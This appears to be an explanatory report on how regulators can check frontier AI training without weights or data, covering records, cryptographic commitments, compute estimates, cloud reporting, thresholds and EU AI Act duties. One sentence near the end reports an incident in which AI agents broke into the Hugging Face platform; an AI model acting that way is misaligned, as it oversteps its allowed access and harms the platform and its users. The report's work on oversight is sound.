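# How much regulators can see of AI model development without access to weights or data

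## What does a regulator need to know, and why are weights and data withheld?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies build them, and governments that have begun to regulate those companies need to know how a model was trained, on what data, and what it can now do. The answers would seem to lie in the training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Most companies keep both secret, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A regulator can still learn a good deal without either, but how much depends heavily on which facts it needs.

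### How developers make a frontier model

Training a model means adjusting its billions of weights, example by example, until its outputs are good. A developer needs data, training code and many specialised chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, developing a leading model from scratch takes tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

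Commercial developers publish little about how they do this. The fullest view comes from an unusually open release of a family of six models by the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which included the data, code, logs and intermediate versions. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), describes the largest model's development from start to finish.

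The team began with the data, which consisted of web text, code, mathematics, scientific papers and roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text (a token is a word or part of one). It made its main choices through small experiments because the next stage, pre-training, uses most of the computing.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of a text and picks up most of its knowledge. The largest K2-Horizon model processed 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps, and the software adjusted the weights at each step. About every 250 steps it also saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point. When the model's error suddenly jumped, the engineers resumed from the latest checkpoint, and 40 times they returned to an earlier one and discarded all the training after it. In one stretch, the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times before going back further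 let it continue. The history of a training run therefore includes many abandoned branches, all of which used chip time.

The team then trained the model on longer and better-chosen documents in a shorter stage. Post-training came next and included reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as searching the web or using software tools, a checking program scores the outcome, and training makes successful behavior more likely. The team trained five specialist versions this way, merged their weights into one model in a few minutes, and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. All of post-training took 13.3 days.

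Next, the developer usually puts a commercial model to use inside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide for developers' safety teams, notes that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. Outsiders know least about this stage. After it, the developer releases the model to customers and keeps updating the weights.

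Every stage of development leaves records, and a regulator can ask for these without asking for the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists what an auditor would want to see, including logs of where training data came from, snapshots of unreleased weights, raw notes from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), unredacted board minutes and incident reports. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) would add records of who approved a large training run, who waived a rule about a data source and who signed off the release.

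A regulator who may want to recheck a training run later has to tell the developer beforehand what to save. The recheck requires a training transcript, meaning the stored record of code, data order and intermediate weights, which developers may not keep in full otherwise. Pre-training the largest K2-Horizon model, for example, produced about 1,800 checkpoints, one every 250 steps. The finished weights take up 758 gigabytes, so a full set would fill more than a petabyte. The team usually kept only about one checkpoint in twenty and had no reason to keep more.

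### Why developers keep weights and data to themselves

The plainest reason to withhold weights is the risk of theft. Those 758 gigabytes took an enormous industrial effort to produce, yet they fit on an ordinary hard drive. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) counted 38 distinct ways an attacker might get at a model's weights. The incentive to steal them is growing as models become more powerful and more expensive to make, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which studied how an intruder might compress weights to sneak them out of a data centre. A stolen copy has the same problems that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes for weights that developers publish on purpose: no one can recall them, users can strip out the safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors what the model then does.

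Another reason for withholding is to protect trade secrets, which lie as much in the data as in the weights. The K2 Team remarks that open releases disclose their methods for building training data less often than anything else. Even companies that release their weights for free withhold these methods, which suggests that they see their competitive advantage there (or their legal exposure, discussed below).

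Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without stealing anything. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) described an operation that targeted the hidden reasoning its models produce before they answer. OpenAI withholds this reasoning from users and says it can help others reproduce the models' capabilities. Developers therefore have a motive to limit even ordinary questions and answers, which affects outside testers too.

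Sharing training data also raises legal concerns. Data scraped from the internet contains personal information about people who never agreed to its use, and giving a regulator a copy spreads that information further. It also contains copyrighted work, and a complete list of training texts would show copyright owners which of their works a developer had used, giving them evidence for a lawsuit.

The final reason for withholding weights is national security. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) observes that major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a security priority. A government that sees a domestic company's model as a strategic asset will not want foreign inspectors to have the weights, and may be uneasy about its own civilian agencies having them.

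Some of these reasons deserve more deference than others. A regulator shares the developer's interest in protecting weights from theft, since a stolen model is a public danger, but has no such interest in shielding the developer from a copyright claim. Companies may refuse access for either reason, so it helps for a regulator to ask which one applies.

### Why a regulator may not want them either

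Anyone who holds a model's weights, including a regulator, becomes a target for hackers. Bank supervisors already face this risk. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, notified Congress of a major breach of its email system (OCC, 2025). An intruder had read staff emails and attachments through an account with administrator privileges, and the OCC wrote to bank chief executives that it was still working out how much highly sensitive information about banks' finances the intruder had reached. According to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025), the hackers spied on more than 100 accounts for over a year. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the agency information electronically, so the breach also reduced what the OCC could see.

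AI regulators face the same hazard. On 22 October 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, detected a cyberattack that disrupted several of its internal applications for around ten days. The Commission confirmed that the attackers used AI tools, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). It said it had found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff as a whole, but it later warned users of its EU Academy website of a data leak, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). An agency in that position might reasonably prefer not to have a frontier model on its servers.

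There is a cost to declining. A regulator without a copy needs the developer's cooperation every time it wants to look again.

### Four questions that need different evidence

"How was this model developed?" is too loose a question to check. It breaks into at least four.

A regulator needs to know how large the training run was. Size usually means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model, which a developer can state as a single number.

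A regulator needs to know whether the training run was done as described, including the data, the code and the order of events. For example, a developer might say that it removed material on dangerous pathogens before training.

Evidence of what the resulting model can do comes mostly from testing, but tests provide little evidence of how it was developed. If a model helps with a cyberattack, its safeguards may have been weak from the start, or someone may have trained good safeguards away later, and the model's answers could look identical in both cases.

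A regulator needs to know whether there were other training runs, because a developer can report one model fully and truthfully while its staff use a stronger one that no outsider knows about. This is a practical worry given how long companies use models internally.

A regulator can answer any one of these questions well and still know nothing about the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest way to organise them. The paper is mainly about treaties between states, but its scheme suits a domestic regulator equally well. The scheme starts from declarations, in which developers and owners of large computing clusters confidentially report what they own and what they ran. Training runs that the developer has reported are called declared, and all others are undeclared.

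A developer's declaration of a training run may be false, so the checker has to establish that the developer did the training it describes, at the size it describes. An honest declaration may still describe a run that breaks a rule, as when a developer openly lists prohibited biological data in the hope that nobody checks. A developer can also leave a run undeclared, either by hiding it inside a data centre the regulator knows about or by building one the regulator doesn't know about. The scheme is attractive because ruling out all four cases would show that all large-scale training complies.

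A developer that wants to cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected. Suppose the checks would expose a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only twice in ten. The developer would build the hidden data centre and be caught about twice in ten, however good the other checks are. Baker and colleagues treat this as an approximation, because a developer might also spread small violations over several routes.

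They also limit their claims to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. They note that checks at that scale could support a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because training on the last small portion takes too little computing to stand out. Some consequential changes also take very little computing, such as the K2 Team's merging of five models, which took minutes.

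### Depth and intrusiveness

The methods a regulator might use differ in depth of oversight and intrusiveness. Depth is how much the regulator can establish about a training run, and with what confidence. Intrusiveness is how much the oversight exposes the developer's secrets, adds security risk, delays its work and costs it money. Deeper oversight is often, though not always, more intrusive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", which it finds sharpest where basic facts, such as the location of computers, could reveal other strategic information.

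But the two can come apart, and a small example shows how. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. Suppose that in March a developer takes the full list of its training files, *f*, adds a long random number, *r*, and puts both through a hash function *H*, a standard procedure that turns any input into a string of fixed length:

*c* = *H*(*r*, *f*)

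With a common choice of *H*, the result *c* is 64 characters long however long the list is. In March the developer sends *c* to the regulator and keeps *r* and *f*. This reveals nothing about the list, because nobody can work back from *c* to the list and the random number stops anyone from testing guesses against *c*. In October something goes wrong with the model, and the regulator asks to see the list on the developer's premises. If the developer has deleted an embarrassing entry since March, the fingerprint of the new list will not match *c*, and the regulator will know that the list has changed.

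The method does not stop a developer from committing to a false account in March, and *c* would not reveal the lie. But the developer must then stick to that account whatever evidence turns up later, and it is hard to lie consistently about a long and complicated process.

Oversight can also be intrusive without revealing much. If a developer handed over its weights, it would expose its most valuable secret, and the regulator would hold hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody can read like a document. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for understanding the inner workings of models inadequate for verifying them reliably, and even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. The regulator could test the model as much as it liked, which would be very useful, but it would have no direct evidence about the training data and no evidence at all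 about other training runs. The Board is more hopeful about verifying facts that do not require reading the weights, such as how much computing a developer used and for what purpose.

Several other tools are meant to let regulators check models in depth while exposing little of what developers want to protect. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In principle, a developer could use one to show that it followed a stated training procedure. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. A developer could load its model into the enclave, a regulator could load confidential test questions, and only the score would come out. Both sides could confirm that the enclave is running the agreed program through attestation, a statement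 signed by the hardware about the software it is running. Chips with such features are already on sale, though the Board doubts that they would withstand every state-level attacker.

### What the regulator sees and what others report to it

A regulator can rely on an intermediary that the developer trusts with its secrets and the regulator trusts to tell the truth, as investors rely on financial auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI. Auditors would have secure access to the company's staff, model internals, training processes and records of how it allocates computing. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

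Under such an arrangement, the auditor may examine the company in depth while the regulator sees only the auditor's conclusion. How much confidence that conclusion deserves depends on what the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues divide this confidence into four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they described as the best that practice had reached in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The auditor's independence also matters, particularly when the company being audited pays for the audit.

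Other intermediaries see less and may be harder to fool. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government before a large training run, and the company that rents out the chips checks for that notification before granting access. This cloud provider knows who is using its machines and roughly how much, and need not know anything about the model. It can help a regulator check the size of a run and find undeclared runs on its own machines. It cannot tell the regulator what the model can do, and developers that own their data centres have no cloud provider to check them.

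## What can reported computing use reveal, and can it be checked?

The easiest fact to report about a training run is how much computing it used. A developer can calculate this from the model's design or from the machines used to train it, and a regulator can compare the two results. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe both methods in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and look for ways to catch a developer who lies about the result.

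### Two ways to count the operations

The parameter method starts from the model's design. A model's parameters are, roughly speaking, its weights. When the model processes a token in training, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

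*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For models that use only part of their network for each token, *N* counts only the active parameters.

The hardware method starts from the machines:

*C* = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration

Peak speed is the number of operations per second listed on the chip's datasheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. It is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another's results.

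Llama 3.1 405B is a good model to try this on. Meta released it in 2024, so it is history by the standards of the field, but Meta documented it far better than most developers document anything. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The parameter method gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This simple version omits some extra computation that long texts require. Erben and colleagues include it and get 4.06 × 10²⁵, only about 6% more.

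For the hardware method, Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A regulator would ask Meta for the utilisation and the duration. Typical values will do for an illustration: 40% utilisation, and 90 days, which is the middle of the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give for leading training runs. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

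16,384 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The two estimates differ by about a third, which is close for such rough inputs. But the typical values used for utilisation and training time are very uncertain. With 20% utilisation over two months the estimate would be 1.7 × 10²⁵, and with 60% over four months it would be 10²⁶, six times as much. Even an outsider who knows exactly how many chips a developer used can only roughly estimate the size of the run without utilisation and training time from the developer's logs.

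Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation, partly because it exposes less. The parameter method requires the developer to disclose the model's architecture and dataset size, which are closely guarded, while utilisation figures are usually less sensitive. The hardware method also works however the developer trained the model. It counts everything the chips did, though, so it cannot separate training techniques that ran on the same chips.

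Calculating computing use from a chip's peak speed can produce errors because that speed depends on the number format. Moving from a 16-bit format to a less precise 8-bit one typically doubles it. A developer who trained in 8-bit numbers but used the 16-bit peak speed in the formula would halve its reported total, perhaps by accident. Raw logs are also a burden for large clusters. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues would let developers report averages for the whole run.

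### What a comparison of the two estimates can catch

Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates, and the regulator would take their geometric mean (the square root of their product) as the official figure. In 23 estimates where developers had disclosed enough to apply both methods, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier research they cite found a difference of at most a factor of two, even where the researchers had to guess some inputs. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance.

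Honest estimates of computing use can differ depending on what they count. When the K2 Team went back to earlier checkpoints, for example, it discarded training that would appear in hardware logs but not in a formula that counts only the tokens used to produce the final weights. Erben and colleagues would exclude discarded experiments from the official total, so a developer would have to subtract them from its hardware figure.

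Reinforcement learning can create a much wider gap. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. A formula that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computing. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves were tailored to the program's abilities at the time and would have been of little use for training anything else. Similarly, as developers of language models do more reinforcement learning, the parameter method will understate the computing used in their runs unless they also count the model's attempts at each task.

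A tolerance of a factor of ten is generous, and taking the geometric mean of the two estimates makes it more so. Suppose that a rule applies to models above 10²⁵ operations, as one does in the EU, and that a developer has used 3 × 10²⁵. It reports an honest hardware estimate but falsifies the parameter estimate as 3.3 × 10²⁴. The estimates differ by a factor of only about nine, and their geometric mean is just below 10²⁵, which hides a training run that used three times the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator examine any large divergence more closely and ask for the inputs behind each estimate, so a developer could not count on going undetected. Still, a regulator would be unwise to accept every gap below a factor of ten.

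A dishonest developer can avoid a gap between the two formulas by dividing both its reported token count and its reported training time by four, so that both formulas give the same false answer. Erben and colleagues concede that the comparison cannot expose this kind of fraud, because the developer supplies every input. The regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to measure the run directly.

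Erben and colleagues suggest adding a third estimate, based on the electricity the run consumed. This helps most when the electricity figure comes from someone other than the developer, such as the power company. Each additional record makes lying more work, because more documents have to agree and more employees have to know about it. They also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers. An engineer who remembers the real token count could expose a fabrication that calculations would not reveal.

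### When a developer can report

A report that arrives after training can be accurate, but it comes too late for the regulator to influence anything. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a developer could notify a regulator:

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate size, most computing available | Very uncertain |
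| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data | Computing needs still unclear |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Design and settings tested in small runs | Methods may still change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and allocated chips | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of real use | Developer has already committed large sums |
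| End of training | Usually 2–6 months after the start | The final figure | Too late for prevention |

Erben and colleagues prefer the moment when the developer commits its resources. By then the developer has finished its small trial runs and can confidently forecast the total computing, but has not yet used most of it. That moment also fits the EU's AI Act, which gives a developer two weeks to notify once it knows that a model will cross the threshold. It is less clear how much warning this gives, because they put the moment at days to two weeks before training in their detailed discussion but at three to four weeks in their summary. They had to infer developers' schedules from limited public information, so some vagueness is to be expected.

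At that point the developer could report its chips, expected utilisation, planned duration and method of estimation. Erben and colleagues propose that it then send a fuller report after training and another when the model is final. The early forecast is useful even if the regulator does nothing with it at first. A developer that forecast using 50,000 chips for three months would struggle to explain a final report of 10,000 chips for one month. But the forecast contains almost no information about the model's dangers, because the model cannot be tested before it exists.

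The scheme also assumes that training has a recognisable start. A developer that updates one model continually for years never commits at a single moment, and one that adds a large amount of reinforcement learning to an old model may skip several of the six stages. For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers give notice when they commit to a plan under which they expect to cross the threshold within a set period.

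### Checks that do not depend on the developer's word

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep records for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies could act as intermediaries between developers and regulators, much as banks do in detecting money laundering. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented, how long it had them and how the chips were connected. If a customer holds tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several months, it is probably training a large model.

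The provider can also calculate the maximum size of the run. It can multiply the number of rented chips by their peak speed, the rental time and an assumed utilisation, or work from measurements such as the data traffic between machines. Erben and colleagues note that either calculation gives only an upper bound, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other things. The bound can still rule out larger runs. For example, a developer that rented enough computing for at most 5 × 10²⁴ operations cannot have done a run of 10²⁵ operations on that provider's machines.

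The provider learns little beyond this. According to Heim and colleagues, without direct access to the code and data, it cannot tell what kind of data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

A developer could hide the size of a run by splitting it among several providers. If the run needs 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the developer could rent a quarter of that from each of four providers, and none of them would see its full size. Splitting may slow training, because chips in different places exchange data more slowly, but a sufficiently motivated developer might accept the delay. To detect this, a regulator would have to combine all four providers' records and recognise that their customers were the same company.

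Customer identification rules would require a cloud provider to record who its large customers are, who ultimately owns them and what they want the computing for. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, would have required American cloud providers to identify and report foreign customers training highly capable models. Such rules make it harder for a developer to hide its total computing use by splitting it up, though it could still use front companies or rent from a provider in a country that does not take part. Jurisdiction is an especially serious problem for the EU because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud providers for records to prove their own compliance.

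This check does not cover developers that own their data centres, including some of the largest AI companies. Others have close partnerships with the cloud companies that serve them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal computing division, so that it could not avoid them by calling its use internal. This would create records, but no independent company would be reporting them. Cloud reporting is therefore most convincing for developers that rent from cloud companies they have no close ties to, and least convincing for companies that build both the models and the data centres.

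For those companies, a regulator could try to track the hardware. Erben and colleagues describe a register of large computing clusters and their owners, which a regulator could build from public announcements, mandatory disclosures and reports of large chip sales. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Sales records are a good start because a developer has to obtain chips even for a secret training run. But a sales record identifies the buyer, who may later resell or move the chips, and it doesn't show how they were used.

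Regulators who want to find every training run above a compute threshold need reports on clusters much smaller than the largest ones. The same executive order required reports of clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size could complete a 10²⁶-operation run in 29 days and a 10²⁵-operation run in under three. A cluster a tenth as large would not have had to be reported, yet it could complete a 10²⁵-operation run in about a month.

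Governments may be able to find unregistered clusters through satellite images and electricity records, because large data centres need big buildings and a lot of power. Erben and colleagues think the search is easier because few organisations own enough chips and the chips are concentrated in a limited number of places. But satellite images do not show which computers are inside a building. Electricity use shows roughly how heavily a facility is being used, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions (meters and network devices inside the data centre could reveal more). Smaller training runs would be especially hard to spot. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, an eighth of the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues see unilateral monitoring as a last resort for actors suspected of persistent fraud, because it is so intrusive.

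The remaining check needs no access to buildings or records. Models that use more training compute tend to do better on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, so a regulator could estimate a model's training compute from its scores. If a model does far better than its reported compute would predict, the regulator could investigate. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that developers say are well below a threshold.

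However, developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines results from many benchmarks and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a regulator whose reference models were a year old would overestimate a new model's compute by a factor of about six, and would then suspect an honest, efficient developer of underreporting. The method would also miss any model that a company keeps for internal use, because it would have no public scores.

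### What a correct figure says about risk

Even if every check works and the regulator has the right number, that number measures only the size of the run, and the regulator cares about what the model can do and how much harm could follow.

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Erben and colleagues show results for 231 language models in which those trained with more compute are better at predicting the next token. Over a decade, training compute grew by eight orders of magnitude while models went from primitive to remarkably capable. The connection is weaker for more specific measures of capability. Compute only weakly predicts average performance over many tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on any one task. This is a problem for regulators, who are usually worried about a specific capability, such as whether a model can help carry out a cyberattack.

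New evidence in December 2026 weakened the connection further. Developers normally keep their training compute secret, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They included some that advanced the frontier, and Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the figure also covers post-training, so it includes the reinforcement learning that a narrower count might have missed.

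Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same discussion, observes that the word "most" in that statement leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. He had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models started with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and now thinks that several of them came in under 10²⁶. His estimate is a useful test of how well outsiders can infer training compute. Nesov follows the subject closely and reasons from prices and chip speeds, but he was apparently wrong by a factor of three or more until the company published a number. Outsiders have no direct way to check that number.

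According to backslashN, the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since a secret project might need less computing than the agreements' designers assumed. Nesov is less pessimistic, because the most dangerous capabilities may still require more than the typical Claude model used. That amount is still large, since a 10²⁶ run at 40% utilisation would occupy 10,000 H100s for almost ten months. But the margin is shrinking, and a regulator who looks only for the very largest runs will miss more of the runs that matter each year.

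Reinforcement learning is one reason that compute has become a less reliable measure of a model's ability. Researchers measure pre-training by its loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pre-training losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had similar losses but scored 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. These comparisons are rough, because Anthropic tested the models under different settings.

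Reinforcement learning uses computing too, so a complete count would include it, but it may improve ability much more per operation. Erben and colleagues write that DeepSeek used about 20% of the computing for its R1 model on post-training and got a disproportionately large improvement in reasoning, though they caution that this is a single example. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which suggests a link but does not prove that they caused it.

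Distillation causes a different problem, because the computing that made a model capable may be counted in another model's total. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10²⁶ operations, then trains a small one on its outputs with 10²⁴. Under the rules that Erben and colleagues propose, the small model's total would include the computing that the large model used to guide its training if the two run together, but not the 10²⁶ operations used to train the large model. The reported figure could be correct and still give a poor idea of what the small model can do. If the large model belongs to another company, the small model's developer may not know how much computing went into it.

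Synthetic data raises the same issue on a larger scale. Erben and colleagues would exclude the computing used to generate ordinary synthetic text, because developers can reuse that text for many models, just as they can reuse text written by people. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals, its explanatory preamble, list synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Whether it is counted could greatly change the reported total for a project like K2-Horizon, which used so much synthetic text.

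Developers could also understate their computing use by combining models. If a developer builds one model out of ten existing models that each used 10²⁵ operations, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, for a total of 10²⁵ rather than 10²⁶. They chose this rule for practicality, since combining models does not add up their abilities, and they had seen no evidence of developers exploiting it. They recognise that a developer could use the rule to hide computing, and they would revisit it if that happened.

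Finally, a model's abilities also depend on how much computing it uses after training. A reasoning model can often solve harder problems if its user lets it work for longer, and the training figure doesn't include that extra computing. In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing rules assuming that more advanced AI would come from bigger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to other methods.

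### The dispute over thresholds

The AI researcher Sara Hooker made a broad case against compute thresholds in 2024, and Erben and colleagues reply to it point by point. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and ability is increasingly unpredictable, with small models often beating larger ones. She thought the thresholds in American and European rules had no clear scientific basis and that a fixed number would soon be out of date. She also argued that policymakers had failed to specify how to count operations in newer kinds of model, and that by looking only at training compute they overlooked data quality and better techniques.

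The reply is strongest on measurement. Hardware records work for almost any kind of model, and Erben and colleagues give detailed rules for the awkward cases, though they accept that the rules will need regular updating. They largely agree that the existing thresholds lacked a clear justification. They propose using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than to mark a fixed level of danger, and having a permanent expert body adjust it.

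They are less convincing on whether compute tracks ability. They correctly point out that the European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its size, so a dangerous small model need not escape regulation. But the regulator first has to find out that the model is dangerous. The main attraction of compute was that it gave an early warning, and a regulator that relies on capabilities instead needs another source for that warning.

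Erben and colleagues acknowledged that compute-based governance would fail entirely if developers could keep improving existing models through post-training at little extra cost. They saw no sign of this in 2025. Yet the three Claude Sonnet models with almost identical pre-training losses had all come out by early 2025. Anthropic had at least some of this evidence but published it only in December 2026. The delay shows that outsiders may be slow to notice if the relationship between computing use and capability breaks down. It doesn't show that this has happened, since large runs still produce the strongest models as far as anyone can tell.

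Proposals now differ on whether to raise or lower the computing threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations because they feared that regulators would have too many models to examine. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point in California, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for models from large developers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone would miss some capable models and had not covered the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform.

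The newer evidence seems to support Anthropic's position better, and that position has a downside for the company, since McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The position also partly answers the worry about how many developers a regulator would have to examine. If the rule covers only large developers, a regulator can lower the threshold without examining every small company and university that crosses it.

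### Reporting more than one number

If training compute alone is a weak guide to ability, developers could report a measure closer to it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use pre-training loss to help set shared limits on development. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But Kaplan notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning instead. OpenAI and Anthropic also measure loss on different text, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss can also overstate gains in capability. Radar Digital reports that METR, an independent evaluator, estimates OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, yet measures of capability have not sped up to match.

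Companies could also report all their computing rather than only individual training runs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing on research that makes models more capable and 19% on serving customers, and leaves 7% idle. They designed the scheme to help slow AI development, but it would also help a regulator that only wants to monitor it.

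Requiring a developer to account for every chip it owns would make false reports easier to detect. A developer that reports only a single training run can understate the computing it used without leaving a trace. If it must also account for all its chips, it has to report the hours it removes from that run under another heading, such as serving customers or idle time, where an auditor can look for them. The auditor would need a reliable count of the company's chips, so undeclared clusters would remain a problem.

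Anthropic has begun to publish such figures about itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing and how much of its research is done by AI, and says that outside evaluators will monitor these measures.

A company could manipulate the categories by describing research on more capable models as safety work or product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for definitions that would make this harder. The simplest would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, which leaves nothing to relabel but gives the company no credit for moving its chips to safety research. They settle for a narrower definition that still errs on the side of counting too much. Anyone who adopts it will have to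 resolve disputes about borderline projects, which the company will usually know far more about than the auditor does.

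## What can regulators now demand by law?

Much of what outsiders know about frontier training comes from companies that chose to publish it, but the European Union can now compel them to disclose much more. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself and fine companies that refuse. California, New York and Illinois have lighter rules, based on safety plans that the developers write themselves.

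### What the EU learns at the start

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over AI. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's current text of the Act, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model qualifying, or of learning that it will. The developer must include enough information to show that the model qualifies, which will usually be a compute figure.

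The developer can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. A developer must wait six months before asking the Commission to reassess such a designation, and must give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets.

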